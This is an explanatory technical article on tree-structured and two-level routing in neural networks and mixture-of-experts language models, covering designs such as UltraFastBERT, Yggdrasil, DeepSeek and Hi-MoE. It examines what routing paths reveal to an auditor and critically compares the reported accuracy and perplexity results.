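The first row is an ordinary dense layer, in which each neuron is a tree with no branches. The last row is the extreme case, with one tree and a path short enough to write on a label. Accuracy tends to fall towards the bottom of the table, which is a reason to choose shapes with long paths.

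Parallel trees also change what counts as a region, because the complete set of paths taken, rather than any single leaf, determines which neurons run. Sedghi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the layer labels points on a checkerboard, and they color each point by its set of paths. With 64 trees, a token's first decision in one tree determines very little about its region, because the token also makes 63 other first decisions, which may divide the space in quite different directions.

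### Yggdrasil: a tree that picks a recurrent expert

Santoni (2026), in *Yggdrasil*, uses a tree to choose something other than an output. The model has no attention. Each layer keeps a state, a vector that it updates with every token, so information from earlier in the text can persist. The tree selects one of 2^D experts, and the expert supplies the rule for the update:

new state = A × old state + input term

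The expert also supplies the weights for the input term and a third matrix that turns the new state into a contribution to the prediction. The text models have four such layers with trees of depth 10, so each layer stores 1,024 experts and uses one per token. Recording a token's path through all four trees takes 40 bits. The models are small, with at most about 470,000 parameters active at a time.

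The router takes as input a vector for the current token and the state of the layer below, which already reflects that token. Santoni leaves out the layer's own previous state. If the choice of expert depended on it, training would have to process positions one after another rather than the whole text in parallel.

The tree receives the lower layer's state because a tree that receives only the token is equivalent to a lookup table, as Santoni proves. The same token always gives the same node scores, so it always takes the same path to the same expert, and a list with one expert per token reproduces the layer exactly. Yggdrasil's bottom layer therefore has no tree and stores an expert for each token. The text models work on bytes, which have 256 possible values, so a token-only tree with 1,024 leaves would leave at least 768 leaves unused.

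This argument doesn't depend on the branching, so it applies equally to a flat gate. It doesn't strictly apply to a tree inside a transformer, where attention has already mixed other tokens into the vector. A trained router might still behave almost like a lookup table there, which is easy to check by logging the paths of one token in many different contexts. If the path is always the same, it records only which token it was, so it is perfectly readable but gives no new information to an auditor who has the text.

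Context also lets the model do tasks that a table cannot, such as remembering the first symbol of a sequence of a's and b's. The same letter has to overwrite the state at the first step and leave it unchanged afterwards. Santoni proves that a single layer that picks its update from the token alone cannot do this, provided no update stretches the state and only finitely many states are reachable. Adding one layer with a depth-2 tree is enough. The lower layer supplies a number that is 0 at the first step and 1 from then on. The root tests whether this number exceeds one half, and the second decision tests whether the current letter is an a. The four leaves are "first step, a", "first step, b", "later, a" and "later, b". The first two write the letter into the state, and the other two leave the state unchanged.

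Every digit of that path has an exact meaning because Santoni chose the weights by hand to prove a theorem. The construction shows what a tree can express, but training may produce something far less tidy.

### Gradients from paths not taken

Like the simplified fast feedforward layer, Yggdrasil runs one path from the start of training, but unlike that layer it passes a gradient to the router. Starting from the root, the training program keeps up to four or eight of the most probable partial paths at each level, and always keeps the one the model follows. It multiplies the branch probabilities along each path, scales the results to sum to 1, and computes the gradient as if the layer had blended the corresponding experts in those proportions.

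Suppose it keeps just two paths, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32. Scaled to sum to 1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The model's output uses only the first expert, but the gradient is computed as if the output were a 0.6 to 0.4 blend of both. This trick, known as a straight-through estimator, is an approximation because the model never produced the blended output. It lets a node learn that the other branch would have done better, and it requires evaluating only a handful of the 1,024 experts.

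Santoni also adds a little random noise to the node scores during training in most of the models. Tokens near a boundary then sometimes cross it, so the experts on both sides can learn from them. Belcak and Wattenhofer's random swaps have a similar effect.

A hard tree with 1,024 separate experts would still have the problem of shrinking batches described above. Santoni's solution is to have every node, including the leaves, store a value called a residual for each expert parameter. An expert's parameter is the sum of the residuals along its path, divided by √(D + 1). Suppose the root of a depth-2 tree stores 0.6 for one parameter, its right-hand child stores 0.3, and the two leaves below that child store −0.1 and 0.2. The two experts then have values of 0.8/√3 and 1.1/√3, or about 0.46 and 0.64, and differ only because of their leaves. Training starts with every residual below the root at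 zero, so all the experts in a layer begin as identical copies and diverge only where the data cause them to.

### Do experts under one branch form a family?

The first digits of a path look like a family name. It is natural to suppose that experts 4 to 7 in the eight-expert example, which share a first digit, resemble one another more than they resemble experts 0 to 3. Whether they do depends a good deal on which weights the design makes them share. For trees of depth 6:

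| Design | Runs for each token, per tree | Shared if two paths part at the last decision | Shared if they part at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedforward network, 2023 | 6 routing neurons, 1 leaf network | no leaf weights | no leaf weights |
| Simplified layer | 7 neurons | 6 of 7 neurons | the root neuron |
| Yggdrasil | 6 comparisons, 1 expert | 6 of 7 residuals | the root's residual |

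When the leaves are separate networks, their grouping into families is nearly arbitrary. For example, a tree can route two-coordinate vectors by testing whether the first coordinate is positive at the root and whether the second is positive at both nodes below. Its four leaves cover the four quadrants. A second tree can test the second coordinate at the root and the first one below, with the leaf networks moved so that each quadrant keeps its leaf. The layer then computes the same function, but leaves that were siblings in the first tree are in opposite halves of the second. In a case like this, the first decision cannot describe a real family, because an equally good tree has different families.

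Not every tree can be rearranged so neatly, since the nodes on one level usually test different things. Soft training tends to make neighboring leaves alike, because tokens near a boundary train the leaves on both sides. This happens at every boundary, including the root's, so the top-left quadrant is as likely to resemble the top-right as the bottom-left, whichever of them is its sibling.

Separate leaves are convenient for editing. With hard routing, changing one leaf's weights changes this layer's output only for tokens in that leaf's region, and Belcak and Wattenhofer list "surgical model editing" among the possible uses of these regions.

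Related paths in the tree run **shared neurons**. In the simplified layer, all tokens that go right at the root, and only those tokens, run the same neuron next. Swapping the order of two tests would change which neurons run for which tokens, and therefore the output. Editing an upper node's output weights would affect every path through it. Sedghi and colleagues reasonably describe the paths as experts that share parameters wherever they overlap.

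The importance of this common part depends on how much each neuron adds to the output. The root neuron runs for both halves and distinguishes them only by being active for one and nearly inactive for the other. Neurons further down may add much larger vectors, or vectors that cancel earlier ones. Even when two paths share six of their seven neurons, the seventh could supply most of the output. Measuring the average size of the contribution at each level would show how much the common part matters.

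**Shared residuals** are an intermediate case. Experts under the same branch share some of their training, since each internal node learns from all the tokens that pass through it. But any set of 1,024 experts remains possible, because training could leave the internal residuals at zero and store everything in the leaves. The same experts can also be grouped differently, as with the quadrants. In Santoni's first-symbol example, the tree could test the letter first and the step second, and the same four experts would do the same job in different families.

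The finished model does not preserve the residuals either, because Santoni adds them up once and stores only the resulting experts. An auditor would have to compare those experts directly to see whether pairs under the same branch are more similar than pairs from different branches. The comparison should treat the parts of an expert separately. On text, giving all the experts in a layer the same matrix A barely reduced accuracy, so experts under the same branch could have similar A matrices without this having much effect on the model's predictions.

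## Two-level gates in large mixture-of-experts models

When large language models use hierarchical routing, it usually has only two levels. The gate chooses one or more groups of experts, then chooses experts within them. The reason for the grouping almost entirely determines what an auditor can learn from the first choice. Engineers have grouped experts by the machine they run on, by their similarity to each other, or by the language they are supposed to handle.

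### What the extra level saves

A flat gate over E experts computes E scores. If the experts are divided into G groups of K, a two-level gate that keeps one group computes G scores to choose the group and K more to choose inside it, for a total of G + K. With 128 experts in 16 groups of 8, the two-level gate computes 24 scores instead of 128.

The total is lowest when G and K are about equal. Kimi K3's 896 experts, for example, would divide into 28 groups of 32 and need 28 + 32 = 60 scores. A gate that keeps several groups must score the experts in each of them, so keeping two of the 28 groups would take 28 + 64 = 92 scores.

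A gate makes this saving only if it chooses a group before scoring the experts. Some grouped designs score all E experts and use the groups to restrict which ones can run. These designs reduce traffic between machines instead, which matters more in models like Kimi K3, where scoring is a tiny part of the arithmetic.

The eight-expert example shows how much the rule matters. The scores were 0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 1.9, −0.4, 2.6, 0.1 and 1.3. Suppose experts 0 to 3 form group A, experts 4 to 7 form group B, and the layer runs two experts.

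| Rule | Scores computed | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|
| Flat gate | 8 | 5 and 3 |
| Score the groups, then the experts in the better group | 2 + 4 | 5 and 7, or 3 and 2 |
| Score all experts, keep the group with the better top pair | 8 | 5 and 7 |
| Score all experts, run the best one in each group | 8 | 5 and 3 |

When the gate scores the groups separately, the result depends on two group scores that the flat gate does not compute. If group A wins, expert 5 does not run, even though it would have had the highest score in the layer. A greedy path through a soft tree can miss the best leaf in the same way.

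### A hundred thousand experts in 2017

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-level gate to large language models. Its model has a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers, a recurrent design older than the transformer. Layers with very many experts use Jordan and Jacobs's two-level formula, except that each gate keeps only its two highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. Each word therefore uses four experts, two from each of two groups, however many the layer stores. During training, the gates add random noise to their scores before choosing.

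The hardware determined the number of groups. On a benchmark of about a billion words, Shazeer and colleagues trained on 16 GPUs and made 16 groups, one for each GPU. But the first gate had its own weights, so it could learn how to divide the words among the groups.

They then trained larger versions on 100 billion words of news. The number of scores in this table is calculated on the assumption that the gate keeps two groups, as in the smaller models.

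| Experts | Groups × experts in each | Scores per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | flat | 32 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 32 × 8 | 48 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 96 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 64 × 64 | 192 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 128 × 128 | 384 | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | 256 × 256 | 768 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 256 × 512 | 1,280 | 29.2 |

A model without experts that used a similar amount of computation had a perplexity of 47.0. The gains stop at the last row, possibly because the layer had become too sparse. With four experts used per word, each of the 131,072 experts trained, on average, on about 3 million of the 100 billion words.

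Here the saving in scores was essential. The vectors had 512 numbers, so a flat gate over 131,072 experts would need about 67 million multiplications per word, not counting the weights that control the noise, while the whole model had a budget of roughly 8 million. By the same count, a two-level gate needs about 0.7 million.

The two kinds of gate can be compared on quality at only one size, 256 experts. On the billion-word benchmark, the flat layer reached a perplexity of 35.7 and the two-level layer 36.0, a small difference that could easily be chance, since each figure comes from a single run. Models that used a similar amount of computation but had no sparse experts were at about 45 or 46. The two-level version also did about 10 per cent more arithmetic per second on each GPU. Shazeer and colleagues remark in a footnote that they had found no need for deeper hierarchies.

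Their examples of specialization come from individual experts in a translation model, such as one that handled "a" in phrases like "plays a central role". They give no such examples for groups of experts, so it remains unknown whether the first gate's choice of group in these models followed a pattern a person could describe.

### Groups that follow the machines

The DeepSeek models instead used groups to limit how many machines a token's vector has to reach. Their gate scores every expert. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general tradeoff as less communication per token at the risk of excluding the expert that fits the token best.

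DeepSeek-V2 limited the number of devices per token. DeepSeek-V3 limits the number of servers, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls "nodes", although they have nothing to do with the nodes of a tree. The model has 256 routed experts and runs 8 of them for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). In training, DeepSeek spread them over eight servers with eight GPUs each, which comes to 32 experts per server. The gate then works in four steps:

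1. It scores all 256 experts as a flat gate does and applies the sigmoid function to each score.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores among the experts there.
3. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals.
4. It runs the eight highest-scoring experts among the 128 on those servers, with weights in proportion to their scores.

The two in the second step is the eight experts divided by the four servers. A separate balancing adjustment also affects which experts are chosen, but not the weights of their outputs.

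The limit of four servers per token makes sense given DeepSeek's network, where GPUs exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second within a server but only 50 between servers. A token's vector therefore crosses the slower link once for each chosen server, and the faster links pass it on to the right GPUs. Without further measures, communication between servers took about as long as computation. With the limit, DeepSeek could hide nearly all of that time by communicating and computing simultaneously.

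If a token's eight highest-scoring experts were scattered at random across the eight servers, they would sit on 5.3 servers on average, and fewer than one token in five would meet the limit without a change of experts. Real choices are not random, and training can adapt to the restriction, so the true share may be quite different. Still, the limit is tight enough that an auditor shouldn't assume the experts that ran were the eight with the highest scores.

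In the small example, the DeepSeek rule adds sigmoid scores of 0.87 and 0.67 for group A, and 0.93 and 0.79 for group B. Group B has the higher total, so expert 7 runs instead of expert 3, even though expert 3 has a higher score. If engineers swap experts 3 and 4 between the two machines and redraw the groups to match, group B contains experts 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the token goes to experts 5 and 3. The path and the output change even though the weights stay the same, so a complete explanation of why expert 7 ran has to include where it was stored.

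Newer models have less two-level routing to explain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek removed the limit on servers and redesigned how it spreads work over machines to keep training efficient. The larger model, V4-Pro, runs 6 of 384 routed experts per token, and V4-Flash runs 6 of 256. DeepSeek does not report how removing the limit alone affected quality, but its engineers evidently preferred to do without it once they could.

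Kimi K3 has no group step either. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project to run the layer faster, describes a single matrix that scores all the experts. The model then selects the highest-scoring ones, again with a balancing adjustment. The project's software stores consecutively numbered experts together, 112 to a GPU when it uses eight GPUs. A log of expert numbers would therefore show which GPUs processed each token, but an expert's location doesn't influence whether it is chosen. At least in these two model families, the leading open-weight designs of 2026 have no first-level decision for an auditor to read.

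### Hi-MoE: every group for every token

Another way to even out the work is to give each machine a fixed number of experts to run for every token. An earlier design called MoGE does this, and Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, build on it with a model they call Hi-MoE. The groups are fixed before training and typically match the GPUs. The gate scores all N experts, turns the scores into probabilities with one softmax, and keeps the best few in each group:

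output = sum over groups m of [ sum over the top K(m) experts i in group m of p(i) × output of expert i ]

Here K(m) is the number of experts that run in group m, usually the same for every group. The gate therefore never chooses a group, despite its name. Molodtsov and colleagues split an expert's probability into a group factor and an expert factor, as Jordan and Jacobs did, but they score all the experts first and then add up the probabilities in each group to get the group's probability. In the eight-expert example, group A has a probability of 0.35 and group B has 0.65, and experts 3 and 5 run with weights of 0.23 and 0.46. A log of which groups ran would list both A and B for every token, so an auditor would also have to log the probabilities to learn anything from the first level.

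The restriction removes most combinations of experts. With 64 experts in four groups of 16 and two chosen from each group, about 207 million sets of eight are possible, roughly 5 per cent of the 4.4 billion that a free choice allows. Hi-MoE adds two terms to the training objective to spread the work over the groups and make the choices inside them more decisive. MoGE has the grouping without these terms, so comparing it with Hi-MoE helps separate the effects of the grouping from those of the terms. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

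| Model and test | Flat gate | MoGE | Hi-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet (%) | 58.61 ± 0.24 | 58.61 ± 0.27 | 59.13 ± 0.19 |
| Language model, perplexity on OpenWebText | 2.985 ± 0.024 | 2.977 ± 0.025 | 2.947 ± 0.019 |

Both models have about a billion parameters. The image classifier has 64 experts in four groups, and the language model has eight experts in four pairs. For a model of this size, values near 3 are more typical of log perplexity than of perplexity, but the comparison is valid either way. Grouping alone did not clearly change quality, and the added terms improved it slightly.

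Grouping made the language model faster on four GPUs. Its gate took 1.6 milliseconds per layer, compared with 1.3 for a flat gate, but the average pass through the whole model fell from 48.0 to 42.3 milliseconds because the GPUs spent less time waiting for each other.

Under the flat gate in this experiment, a token's four experts came from an average of 3.142 of the four groups. Choosing four of the eight experts at random would give 3.143. The flat gate therefore spread its choices over the groups about as widely as random selection would, as one would expect if the groups are only places to store experts.

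The largest test compared Hi-MoE with OLMoE, an openly documented flat design. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, used eight experts per token, and were trained on 58.5 billion tokens. Hi-MoE had lower perplexity on 10 of 11 text collections, by between 1.2 and 7.6 per cent, and was 0.3 per cent worse on the other. The headline improvement of 5.6 per cent is based on the average perplexities, which gives the most weight to collections that are hard to predict. Averaging the 11 percentage changes instead gives an improvement of 4.7 per cent.

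Scores on question sets also rose in 9 of 12 cases, but some of these gains mean little. On the science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, the score rose from 21.2 to 25.9 per cent, but guessing would give 25. The comparison lacks a grouped model without the extra training terms, so we can't tell from it how much the hierarchy itself contributed at this scale.

Molodtsov and colleagues claim that the groups specialize. They show an image of people in which one group of the image classifier focuses on hands and a rail, one on light-colored objects, one on dark objects and one on body parts. The image suggests specialization, but nobody has tested whether those descriptions predict what the groups do on new images. Molodtsov and colleagues leave the use of groups for interpretability to future work.

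### Groups made from similar experts

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the MoE LLM Trilemma*, let the experts themselves determine the groups. In models with up to 256 experts, their program pauses every 100 training steps and compares the experts in two ways. It treats each expert's weights as one long vector and measures the cosine between two such vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It also keeps a running average of the tokens each expert has received and compares those averages in the same way. The default mixture is:

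similarity = 0.7 × weight similarity + 0.3 × token similarity

A clustering procedure then forms G groups of equal size, moving borderline experts where necessary. It keeps the old groups if the new ones would raise the average similarity by less than 0.01.

This gate really does choose a group first. Each group has a learned vector u(g), and each expert has a learned vector v(i). For a token x:

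p(g) = softmax of u(g) · x over all G groups

p(i) = softmax of v(i) · x over the K experts in the chosen group

The gate typically selects one group and, for example, two experts within it. In the main experiments, 32 experts are divided into eight groups of four, so the gate computes 12 scores instead of 32.

Experts in the same group also share most of their weights. The model stores one full matrix per group, which is the average of its experts' matrices, and a small correction for each expert, which is the product of two thin matrices. This sharing guarantees that the experts in a group are related, whereas training in Yggdrasil could bypass the family structure by putting all the differences in the leaves.

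The reason experts end up in the same group is less clear than the formula suggests. Comparing two experts' weights position by position is a poor test of whether they do the same thing, because they could hold identical neurons in a different order. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Molodtsov and colleagues trained, the cosine between experts' weights was only about 0.01. If the experts that Zhu and colleagues trained are as dissimilar at the first clustering, after 200 training steps, the token averages probably determine the groups. After that, the shared matrix makes the members' weights similar, so later clusterings tend to keep them together. The groups could therefore reflect which tokens the experts happened to receive very early in training.

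The experiments used a 12-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers. GLUE is a collection of English comprehension tasks on which higher scores are better.

| Model | Parameters | GLUE score | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Tokens per second, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 110 million | 83.8 | 29.8 | 9,800 |
| Flat gate, 32 experts | 875 million | 85.1 | 24.5 | 7,200 |
| Clustered, 32 experts | 188 million | 83.5 | 26.8 | 8,500 |

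Zhu and colleagues' clustered model does worse than the flat one on both tests, and on GLUE it falls slightly behind even the dense model. These results contradict their claim that the design matches the quality of standard mixture-of-experts models. GLUE scores varied by only about 0.2 points over three runs, so the gap of 1.6 points is not noise. The clustered model is much smaller than the flat one, however, and runs faster.

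The two-level gate doesn't seem to cause the loss. Replacing it alone with a flat gate gave a GLUE score of 83.4 and reduced speed on that test from 10,200 to 9,100 tokens per second. How the groups form mattered more, since fixed groups scored 82.0. Removing the shared matrices did not help either (83.3), so the cause of the loss remains unexplained.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. A version with 750 million parameters supposedly scores 66.8 per cent on MMLU after training on 1.4 billion tokens. The models of Molodtsov and colleagues had about nine times as many parameters and forty times as much training text, yet scored close to chance. The comparisons within GLUE are more credible, but they also deserve some caution until someone replicates them.

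Regrouping also makes training logs harder to audit. "Group 3" may contain different experts 100 steps later, so an auditor can compare logs from different stages only if someone has also saved the membership lists. Zhu and colleagues measured quality, speed, memory and balance, but did not examine what the tokens sent to a group have in common.

### Groups with a name

A first gate can also learn to predict a label that people already use. The training text then comes with the right group for each token or passage, and the training program adds a penalty for choosing a wrong one:

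total loss = prediction loss + c × (−log p(correct group))

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty. DLG-MoE, a 2024 speech recognizer for conversations that switch between languages, has two gates. The first identifies the language and sends the audio to that language's group of experts. The second, trained without labels, chooses among the experts in that group. THOR-MoE, a 2025 translation design, predicts the domain or language of a text and uses the prediction to limit the experts available to each token.

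In DeepSeek-V3, "group 3" means the third server. In the clustered model, it means four experts that resembled each other at the last regrouping, and an auditor would have to study their tokens to learn more. In a model with a language gate, it can mean French. Of these three, only the language gate's named category lets an auditor learn something about the input before studying the model.

The name also makes the first decision easy to check. An auditor can take labeled recordings and count how many French passages go to the French group, without first having to invent a description of the group and test whether it fits, as Lasy and colleagues did for flat gates. If the gate sends Haitian Creole to the French group, the auditor also learns which group of weights handled it and can investigate whether the output suffered.

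The path is evidence about the model only when the gate infers the label. If the label comes from outside, such as from a user's language setting, the path just repeats it.

A correct name for a group of experts describes only the first gate's decision. In DLG-MoE, the second gate may divide French speech by accent, by topic or by nothing recognizable. A correct name also isn't evidence that the choice of group affects performance. Testing that would require sending French speech to another group and measuring any drop.

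DeepSeek-V4 shows that a routing rule can be completely known in advance without producing meaningful categories. In its first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed formula called a hash function assigns experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary, so the whole assignment could be printed as a table before the model processes any text. V4-Pro has 384 experts, uses six per token and has a vocabulary of about 128,000. If the hash spreads the vocabulary entries evenly, each expert would get about 2,000 of them, and these need not have anything in common except the result of the formula.

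## What depth costs in accuracy and speed

The largest models use at most two levels of routing. Experiments with deeper trees, mostly in small models, give some idea of what a developer would lose by adopting them. A deeper tree sends each token through more decisions in sequence and usually leaves it with a smaller share of the layer's neurons. Most experiments change both at once, so a drop in accuracy may come from the branching or from using fewer neurons.

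### A shorter record and a lower score

Belcak and Wattenhofer trained UltraFastBERT in twelve shapes, each for one day on one GPU, with 3,072 to 4,608 neurons stored in each layer. They then fine-tuned each model on the GLUE tasks. In the table, the number of decisions per layer (trees times depth) is also the number of bits in a token's full path. The table has a separate column for CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, on which guessing scores about 0.

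| Trees × depth | Decisions per layer | Neurons used | GLUE without CoLA | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 × 0 | 0 | 100% | 83.8 | 48.4 | 79.9 |
| 1,536 × 1 | 1,536 | 66.6% | 83.1 | 47.5 | 79.2 |
| 512 × 2 | 1,024 | 42.9% | 83.3 | 46.2 | 79.2 |
| 256 × 3 | 768 | 26.7% | 82.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |
| 128 × 4 | 512 | 16.1% | 83.5 | 45.9 | 79.3 |
| 64 × 5 | 320 | 9.5% | 83.3 | 46.1 | 79.1 |
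| 32 × 6 | 192 | 5.5% | 82.8 | 40.6 | 78.1 |
| 16 × 7 | 112 | 3.1% | 82.1 | 41.5 | 77.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 1.8% | 81.9 | 32.7 | 76.5 |
| 4 × 9 | 36 | 1.0% | 82.0 | 31.8 | 76.4 |
| 2 × 10 | 20 | 0.5% | 82.0 | 35.4 | 76.9 |
| 1 × 11 | 11 | 0.3% | 82.3 | 37.1 | 77.3 |

The model in the last row uses 12 of 4,095 neurons, which is 0.3 per cent. The figure of 0.03 per cent in parts of the paper's body is a misprint.

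The dense layer in the first row has no decisions to record. One level of branching produces the longest record, because each of 1,536 small trees makes its own decision. The branching models with 64 or more trees score between 78.8 and 79.3, about the same as the 79.3 of an ordinary BERT with the same training. With 64 trees of depth 5, a token uses under a tenth of the neurons, but its record still takes 320 bits. Going from 128 trees of depth 4 to a single tree of depth 11 shrinks the record from 512 bits to 11, and the average score falls from 79.3 to 77.3.

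Small differences in this table mean little. The 3,072 × 0 model scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary BERT, though their designs are almost the same. The lowest average is at 36 decisions rather than 11, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that one tree works better than four.

Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute most of the decline to CoLA. CoLA makes up one ninth of the published average, so its fall from 45.9 to 37.1 explains about half of the two points lost between 128 × 4 and 1 × 11. Their explanation better fits the final model, a single tree of depth 11 trained for two days instead of one. That model scored 83.0 on the other tasks but only 35.1 on CoLA, and CoLA accounts for about two thirds of the gap between it and the dense model in the first row. The final model is nearly as good as the dense one on most tasks but much worse at judging grammar, while a developer who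 looked only at the average would see a slightly weaker model.

Without CoLA, the final model and the original BERT both average 83.0, so Belcak and Wattenhofer call them on par. That match depends on one task, spotting duplicate questions, where they list the original BERT at 71.2 and every model they trained at 86 or more. A gap that large probably comes from a different scoring rule. With that task also excluded, the original BERT averages 84.8 and the final model 82.6.

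### Too many regions

In UltraFastBERT, the number of neurons a token uses falls from 640 in the 128 × 4 model to 12 in the 1 × 11 model, so the table doesn't show the effect of branching separately from that of sparsity, the share of neurons left idle. Belcak and Wattenhofer came closer to separating the two in the first fast feedforward paper, where they trained a single layer to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Every leaf had 32 neurons, and they made the tree deeper by adding leaves, so each image used between 33 and 37 neurons at every depth.

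| Depth | Leaf neurons stored | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Dense layer of the same width, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 85.8 | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 128 | 90.1 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 256 | 91.2 | 44.4 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 512 | 96.2 | 43.7 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 53.0 |

Extra width made the dense layer more accurate on new images but made the tree less accurate on them, even though it helped the tree memorize its training images. This is the overfitting form of overfragmentation. The deepest tree reached its best test accuracy after nine passes through the data and its best training accuracy after 180, so most of what it learned in training did not improve its accuracy on new images.

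The other form of overfragmentation, the shrinking batch, lowers training accuracy too. With 128 leaves and a batch of 256 images, each leaf receives only two images per update on average. On a set of handwritten digits, trees with single-neuron leaves memorized 83.4 per cent of the training images at depth 4, but only 77.3 per cent at depth 5, with twice as many leaves. Belcak and Wattenhofer noticed that deeper trees benefited from larger batches and smaller learning rates, but they kept the same settings at every depth in this experiment, so some of the loss is due to tuning.

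Those figures are also the best of ten runs, and the runs varied widely. On the MNIST digits, the smallest tree, with two leaves of eight neurons, had a best test accuracy of 93.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 16.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the dense layer. *Enhancing Fast Feed Forward Networks with Load Balancing* (2024) removed most of this variation by adding a "master leaf", a network of eight neurons that processes every image, and a term that evens out the use of leaves. The same tree then scored 94.8 per cent, close to the dense layer's 95.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

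But an eight-neuron leaf and an eight-neuron master leaf together have 16 neurons, as many as the dense layer, so adding the master leaf eliminated the saving in this case. In networks with 128 leaf neurons, where a saving remains, the typical improvement was 1.3 points instead of 3.8. A master leaf also contributes to every output without appearing in the path, so an auditor would have to account for it separately.

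Depth reduced accuracy less inside a transformer. Belcak and Wattenhofer replaced the feedforward blocks in a four-layer vision transformer with trees that divided 128 neurons into smaller leaves as depth increased. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.7 per cent with dense blocks to 83.6 at depth 2, 81.6 at depth 5 and 79.8 at depth 7. They attribute the smaller drop to the transformer's several layers. Going from depth 6 to depth 7 saves no neurons, because it replaces a leaf of two neurons with a leaf of one and adds a node to the path.

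These accuracies are the best of three training settings, one of which froze every boundary in the tree at its random starting position. A transformer can learn to work around random boundaries, so good accuracy alone does not show that the tree's decisions reflect anything the network learned.

### Language models up to 1.3 billion parameters

Sedghi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters with dense blocks, trees, or flat mixtures of experts about as sparse as the trees. The flat mixtures ran two experts per token. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

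| Tree depth | Neurons used by the tree | Perplexity, tree | Perplexity, flat mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 25.9 ± 0.1 | 25.8 ± 0.3 (8 experts) |
| 5 | 10% | 27.7 ± 0.3 | 26.7 ± 0.4 (21 experts) |
| 7 | 3% | 29.4 ± 0.3 | 29.3 ± 0.1 (106 experts) |

The dense model's perplexity was 23.8, so the trees were 9, 16 and 24 per cent worse. The flat mixtures were worse by nearly as much, which suggests that most of the increase comes from leaving neurons unused and only a little from choosing them with a tree. At depth 5 the flat mixture's perplexity is one point lower than the tree's, more than the variation between runs would explain. The comparison at depth 7 gives the tree a slight advantage, because the tree uses 3.1 per cent of the block's neurons, while two of the 106 experts make up 1.9 per cent if the experts divide the block evenly.

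In their 2023 image tests, Belcak and Wattenhofer found that trees reached 41 to 46 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 29 to 35 per cent for flat mixtures. But the flat mixtures never got above 66 per cent even on the training images, which Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute to the random noise that the gates add to spread work across the experts. Whatever the cause, the flat mixtures were poorly trained, so the language models are a better guide to how the two compare.

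Other work points to a small penalty for hierarchy. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) compares several ways of choosing among very many small experts. Its hierarchical router generally had the worst perplexity, usually worse than an ordinary mixture with fewer, larger experts. The paper suggests this is because the groups do not overlap, so an expert useful to many kinds of token can run only when its own group is chosen. The same restriction applies in a binary tree, where a neuron below the root cannot run for tokens sent down the other branch. *BRANCH-MoE* (2026), which places experts at the leaves of a binary tree, concludes that such a router can preserve task quality, but its evidence comes from small standard datasets in the UCI collection instead of language modeling.

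Sedghi and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column below gives the average score on seven multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, with no examples in the prompt.

| Feedforward block | Training | Perplexity, SlimPajama | Perplexity, WikiText | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | 43.1 |
| Trees, depth 4 | 26 billion tokens | 16.6 | 18.1 | 43.0 |
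| Trees, depth 6 | 26 billion tokens | 17.6 | 20.0 | 40.6 |
| Trees, depth 4 | pretrained attention, then 26 billion | 13.4 | 14.6 | 43.8 |
| Trees, depth 6 | pretrained attention, then 26 billion | 14.1 | 15.0 | 43.0 |
| Dense, original OPT model | 300 billion tokens | 13.1 | 14.3 | 51.4 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that the models match dense baselines while activating fewer than 5 per cent of the block's units. With equal training, perplexity is about 5 per cent worse at depth 4 and 11 to 16 per cent worse at depth 6. These models also exceed the 5 per cent limit, since by the layer's formula a token uses 16 per cent of the neurons at depth 4 and 5.5 per cent at depth 6. Only the depth-7 trees in the small model are clearly below 5 per cent, and their perplexity rose by 24 per cent.

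The average test score at depth 4 fits the claim, but it is a coarse measure. Guessing would score about 36 per cent on these seven tests, and all the models trained on 26 billion tokens scored within about eight points of that. One of the tests, OpenBookQA, also gave odd results. The dense model and the first depth-4 model both scored 27.2 per cent, while the other three tree models scored between 15 and 17, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The scoring rule may have differed between models. Leaving that test out narrows the gap between dense and depth 6 from 2.5 points to 0.9. On the harder MMLU exam, where guessing would also score 25 per cent, every model scored between 25 and 27, so the slightly higher scores of some sparser models are not evidence that they are better.

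The models with pretrained attention have perplexities of 13.4 and 14.1, against 15.8 for the dense baseline, but the comparison favors them. Sedghi and colleagues kept the attention layers and other components of the original OPT model, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and replaced only its feedforward blocks with new, random trees. The dense baseline was trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens. A fair test would give new dense blocks the same pretrained attention and the same further training, but they did not run one.

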